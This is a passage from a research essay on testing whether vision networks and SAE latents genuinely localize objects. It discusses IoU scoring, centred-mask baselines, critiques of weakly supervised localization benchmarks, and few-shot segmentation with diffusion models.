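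*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tests whether networks use the information that a linear probe reads. It applies the kind of swap described earlier to two states of a physical system, along the probe's direction. The probe read the energy of a simulated pendulum with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and that of an orbiting body with an $R^2$ of 0.80, but the swap had practically no effect in either case. The swap changed only one direction, so the networks may have used other copies of the same information.

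A swap would be less informative about the force. Liao and Cao treat quantities that are linear functions of the network's output as a special case, because changing such a quantity automatically changes the output. Acceleration comes close to this, since it depends linearly on the predicted next position. Replacing it could move the planet in the expected direction even if the network had learned nothing about gravity. A better test would be to change the distance that the network represents and measure the effect on the acceleration. If the network has learned an inverse-square law, doubling the distance should reduce the acceleration to a quarter.

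Researchers could also settle much of the dispute over fine-tuning with existing methods. The inductive-bias scores need only a set of predictions from each small dataset, and either a fine-tuned network or a linear readout on a frozen network can supply them. Running both on the same 100 datasets, with trained and untrained networks, would show how much of the poor result comes from changing the weights.

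## Finding objects in images from a few labelled examples

Images seem to offer a cleaner test of whether a model learned a feature on its own. A network trained on captioned photographs may learn from "a dog in a park" that a dog is present, but the caption doesn't show which pixels belong to the dog. If a "dog" feature fires on just those pixels, the network has apparently learned to locate the dog without being trained on its position. Researchers therefore often check visual features by *localization*, which means marking where in an image an object or part appears.

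### From patches to a score

A vision network with 14-pixel patches computes 256 activations for a 224 by 224 image, one for each square of a 16 by 16 grid. In a typical set-up, described in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), each patch has an activation with 768 entries, which an SAE rewrites as 8,192 latents. The test then has three steps:

1. Choose a feature, such as one latent or a probe's direction, and compute its strength $s_p$ at every patch $p$.
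2. Mark each patch where $s_p \ge \tau$, for some threshold $\tau$.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image and compare the marked area with a mask that a person has drawn over the object.

The usual score is *intersection over union* (IoU). If $A$ is the person's mask and $B$ the marked area,

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

Suppose the object covers 40 of the 256 patches and the feature marks 50, 30 of them correctly. The IoU is 30/(40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. Accuracy over all patches would be 88%, but marking no patches would give 84%. When an image has several labelled classes, researchers usually report the mean IoU (mIoU) over the classes, often including the background.

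### Passing without a model

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a fixed guess can do well. Take a 100 by 100 image containing a 60 by 60 object that lies 10 pixels right of centre and 10 pixels below it. A centred 60 by 60 box overlaps the object in a 50 by 50 square, which gives

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{2{,}500}{3{,}600 + 3{,}600 - 2{,}500} \approx 0.53 .$$

Tests with boxes commonly count an IoU of 0.5 as a success, so this centred box passes even though it doesn't depend on the image. It would still pass if the object were 11 pixels off centre both horizontally and vertically. But it would score only 0.25 against a 30 by 30 object in the exact centre. A centred guess is therefore most plausible as a rival explanation when each image contains one large object.

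The readout can also contain the same assumption. *SC-VAE* (2023) separates objects from backgrounds by grouping sparse codes, without using location labels. But it uses boundary connectivity, a rule of thumb that treats regions along the image's edge as background. This rule suits its test images of single birds, flowers and skin lesions, so it may account for some of the success. A mask that follows an object's outline doesn't prove that the network learned anything, since saliency maps from networks with random weights can also follow outlines.

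### The hidden location labels

The best-known warning comes from *weakly supervised object localization*, where a network learns from whole-image labels such as "duck" and must then draw a box around the duck. The standard method is class activation mapping (CAM). It uses a classifier that averages its activations over all positions before it scores each class. Taking the average after the weighting gives the same result, so the class score is also an average of scores at individual positions:

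$$h_c = \sum_d W_{cd}\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} g_{dij}\Big) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_d W_{cd}\,g_{dij}\Big) .$$

Here $g_{dij}$ is entry $d$ of the activation at position $(i,j)$ on an $H \times W$ grid, and $W_{cd}$ is its weight for class $c$. The last bracket is CAM's map for class $c$.

CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Researchers later developed methods to cover the whole object, for example by hiding parts of the image during training, and reported large improvements. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the share of images given both the right species and a good enough box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

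In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that these improvements were mostly illusory. The methods didn't train on location labels, but their developers had used such labels to choose the threshold and other settings. Some did this by looking at a few results, and others by comparing settings on the test set itself.

Choe and colleagues argue that some location labels are necessary, because whole-image labels can't always separate an object from its surroundings. Suppose 60% of the water patches in a dataset come from duck photographs, but only 50% of the patches showing webbed feet do, because geese have them too. Even a perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates "duck" would rank water above feet, so no threshold could include the feet and exclude the water. Adding photographs of water without ducks would help.

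They therefore gave every method the same small set of images with location labels for choosing its settings, and kept a separate test set. They compared CAM with five later methods, using three network designs and 30 random combinations of settings for each method. They also included two baselines, a network trained directly on the location labels (10 images per class for ImageNet and 5 for the other two datasets) and a blob in the centre of every image.

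| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best later method on each dataset | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Direct training on the location labels | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| Centred blob | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |

The first two columns give the percentage of images with an IoU of at least 0.5, and the third gives average precision over pixels. Averaged over the three datasets, the best later method beat CAM by only 0.2 points. Much of the earlier progress had come from the choice of threshold. The new methods produced more spread-out maps, which gave better boxes at a fixed threshold, but the advantage mostly disappeared when each method was tested at its own best threshold.

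Direct training did better than all the other methods. It overtook CAM with one or two labelled images per class on CUB and OpenImages, and with 8 to 10 on ImageNet. These counts are per class, so one image for each of CUB's 200 species gives the network 200 labelled birds, from which it can learn to find birds in general. The comparison was fair because the other methods had used the same labels for tuning.

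A map that produces a better box may also describe the network less accurately, because the box score measures agreement with a person's idea of where the object ends. If a classifier recognises ducks by their faces, a map that marks only the face could be more faithful than one that covers the whole duck.

### Evaluation since 2020

Choe and colleagues later recommended averaging results over IoU cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and testing the network at the end of training instead of at its best checkpoint. These changes did not alter their main conclusions. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, point out that some newer methods still use the test set for tuning. They also object that Choe and colleagues' protocol uses human-drawn boxes to choose settings and picks the best threshold on the test set.

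They tried replacing the human boxes with automatic ones. The table shows how often CAM then reached an IoU of 0.5.

| Source of the boxes used for choosing the network and threshold | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.2% | 63.9% |
| A network trained on human boxes from other datasets | 68.9% | 62.9% |
| CLIP, a network trained on images and captions | 68.0% | 63.9% |
| Selective Search, a method without learning | 22.8% | 45.9% |
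| No boxes, only class labels | 29.4% | 46.8% |

Taking the threshold from the test set raised CAM's score on CUB only slightly, from 69.2% to 70.4%. Having no boxes at all lowered the score by about 40 points. One reason is that localization on CUB peaked early in training and then got worse while classification kept improving, so choosing the best classifier meant choosing a poor localizer.

The newest of the eight methods that Murtaza and colleagues tested, from 2023, depended much less on boxes. It reached 70.2% on CUB with class labels only and 90.9% with human-drawn boxes for tuning, close to the 94.0% they cite for direct training. So methods have improved since 2020, although the highest scores still depend on location labels.

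### One or ten labelled images

Image generators are a natural place to look for features that mark objects. A *diffusion model* generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can obtain its activations for a real photograph by adding some noise to the photograph and running the model on the result. In *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models*, Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on such activations to classify each pixel. *Not All Diffusion Model Activations Have Been Evaluated as Discriminative Features* (2024) repeats this set-up with 30 labelled images of horses and ten small networks that together classify each pixel.

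In *SLiMe*, Khani, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of labelled images to one. They used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. For each token in the text, the model computes an attention map showing which parts of the image relate most to that token. They kept the model fixed and adjusted the vectors that represent the tokens until one token's map matched the wheels in the labelled image, another's matched the windows, and so on. They then used the same vectors to find those parts in new images.

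Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) also started from Stable Diffusion in *Concept Replacer*, but retrained some of its attention weights. They aimed to find unwanted content while the model generates an image and replace only that part. The table compares the methods' mIoU on parts of cars and faces. SegGPT is a network already trained on many human masks.

| Method | Cars, 1 image | Cars, 10 images | Faces, 1 image | Faces, 10 images |
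|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegGPT | 53.3 | not reported | 57.1 | not reported |
| Baranchuk and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 60.1 | 78.0 |
| Khani and colleagues | 61.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 75.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64.3 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

These methods use the labels differently, so equal scores would not mean equally good features. Baranchuk and colleagues' networks can combine activations in many ways, which may be why they do poorly on faces with one labelled image but beat Khani and colleagues' method with ten. Zhang and colleagues' method changes the model, so its success is weaker evidence about what the original model represented. Khani and colleagues' method has the least freedom to fit the labels, though their ten-image runs used an eleventh labelled image for validation. They also designed a way of combining attention maps that raised the score for cars from 62.7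 to 68.3, so part of the method's success comes from the readout.

"One image" also understates the amount of labelling. A 256 by 256 mask labels 65,536 pixels, although neighbouring pixels are so similar that they provide far fewer independent examples.

Neither Khani and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report results for an untrained network, a fixed mask, or a segmentation network trained only on the same images. A fixed mask would be an especially useful control for faces, because the photographs are portraits with similar layouts. Copying the one labelled mask onto every new portrait would probably give a good score for the face as a whole. Cars vary more, so a fixed mask is less likely to explain Khani and colleagues' IoU of 65.0 for wheels after one example.

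*FROST* (2026) relies even less on labels. It uses a frozen DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images, and finds the matching region in a new image without further training. With one labelled image, it scored 70.1 on the PASCAL benchmark and 48.4 on COCO. SegIC, a competing method, scored higher on both (85.6 and 71.1) but only 27.1 on skin lesions, where *FROST* scored 52.6. The lesion result seems promising, but lesions tend to be near the middle of the photograph, so it would help to compare it with a baseline that always predicts the centre.

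### Finding an object by its name

Some methods need no labelled masks at all to produce a map. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, added tokens for concepts such as "dog" and "sky" to Flux, a newer diffusion model. These tokens can take in information from the image without affecting it. If $o_x$ holds the attention layer's outputs for the image patches and $o_c$ its outputs for the concepts, the map is

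$$\phi = \text{softmax}(o_x\, o_c^{\top}) ,$$

so each patch's score for "dog" depends on how well it matches "dog" compared with the other concepts. Helbling and colleagues average the maps from the last 10 of 18 layers and use the average score as the threshold.

On ImageNet-Segmentation, this gave an mIoU of 71.0. The method received a label for each image, the object's name, but not the object's location. The masks may also have helped indirectly, because Helbling and colleagues compared layers and other design choices on this benchmark and chose the amount of added noise by segmentation performance. But the method beat the best rival by a wider margin on a second dataset, PascalVOC (76.5 against 64.3), so tuning to the first benchmark is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

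Most images in ImageNet-Segmentation have one central object, the same weakness as in the original saliency-map tests. The attention maps of DINO, an older relative of DINOv3, scored 69.4 without being given the object's name, so a method that only finds whatever stands out can get nearly the same score. PascalVOC images with several kinds of object are a harder test, and on these Helbling and colleagues' method scored 51.4, compared with 38.1 for the best rival. They didn't test a centred mask or an untrained network, but a centred mask would have trouble separating a dog from the person beside it.

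Their comparison also shows that scores depend heavily on the readout. Seven ways of making maps from CLIP scored between 32.9 and 62.0 on ImageNet-Segmentation. Within Flux, the same basic method of matching patches to concepts scored 29.7 on one set of internal vectors and 71.0 on another. A bad mask is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent an object's position.

CLIP can locate objects well with a suitable readout. Murtaza and colleagues made their automatic boxes by giving CLIP the name of the object and setting the threshold from the map itself. These boxes had an average IoU of about 0.69 with human boxes on CUB and 0.64 on ImageNet. This is good evidence that training on captions can produce usable information about position, although we would need the average IoU of a centred box to know how much of the score is due to CLIP.

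### Scores for SAE concepts

Researchers often support the claim that an SAE latent represents an object by showing a few heat maps. *SALVE* (2025) presents maps that highlight a church and a springer spaniel as strong evidence of localized concepts. A few pictures with one main object are weak evidence, for the reasons above. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP using images that activated their latents. Some trained latents were clearer, but many were ambiguous at two of the four layers, so the difference was not always sharp.

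*ConceptScope* (2025) treats each latent's activations as a rough mask and measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. The latents scored 0.399, while attention maps from two vision-language models scored 0.302 (LLaVA-NeXT) and 0.098 (BLIP-2). But *ConceptScope* uses the masks in the training images to pick the best latent for each class, whereas the attention maps come from the class name. A fairer comparison would use the same masks to pick the best attention map and include a random dictionary.

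*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests only whether the patch where a latent fires most strongly lies inside the object's box. If the box covers 36% of the image, a random point would pass 36% of the time, and the centre of the image would pass more often in most photographs. A language model also first discards latents whose descriptions don't match an object in the image, so a "dog" latent that fires strongly on a picture without a dog doesn't count as an error.

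Low scores should also be compared with a baseline. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts the layout of a generated image from SAE latents at the first step of generation, with an IoU of about 0.26. Finding any layout information that early is surprising. But the centred box in the earlier example scored 0.25 against a small object in the middle, so predicting an average layout for every image might score about as well.

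An SAE can also score badly because it splits an object into pieces. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares standard SAEs on DINOv2 with a design that allows for concepts extending smoothly across an image. The new design matched human masks better but reconstructed activations less accurately. Human masks are mostly smooth, so the new design may have an advantage even if its latents are no closer to the network's own concepts. Blurring the standard SAE's maps would be a simple control.

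### What a correct mask leaves open

A correct mask shows that we can recover an object's position from the feature. This can be easy, because each patch's activation usually keeps a lot of information about that patch's own pixels. For example, a feature that responds to yellow will accurately mark a lemon on a white table. The feature should therefore have to beat a centred mask and a network trained directly on the same labels, as well as the usual untrained network.

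Even then, the feature might respond to something that usually appears with the object. Images that show one without the other, such as ducks on grass or water without ducks, are more informative than additional ordinary photographs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use pairs of artificial images that differ in only one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They first find the latents that best match each attribute in labelled images. The latents for "striped belly" should then start firing when the stripes appear and stop when they disappear.

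Klotz and colleagues use labels for whole images, but the same approach would work for masks. They also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size, to correct for chance matches. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. If this is also true of localization, the SAE with the best masks could have worse features.

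To call the concept the model's own in the strongest sense, researchers also need evidence that the model uses it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms by vision-language models that look for construction workers in danger of being struck by machinery. As its title indicates, a model's expectations about which objects usually appear together can outweigh visual evidence of where they are. A feature in such a model could mark the worker and the excavator perfectly but have little effect on the model's warning. Researchers could test this by moving the "worker" feature from patches beside the excavator to patches far from it, at a layer early enough for the change to affect the answer. If the model uses the worker's position, it should become less likely to report a hazard.
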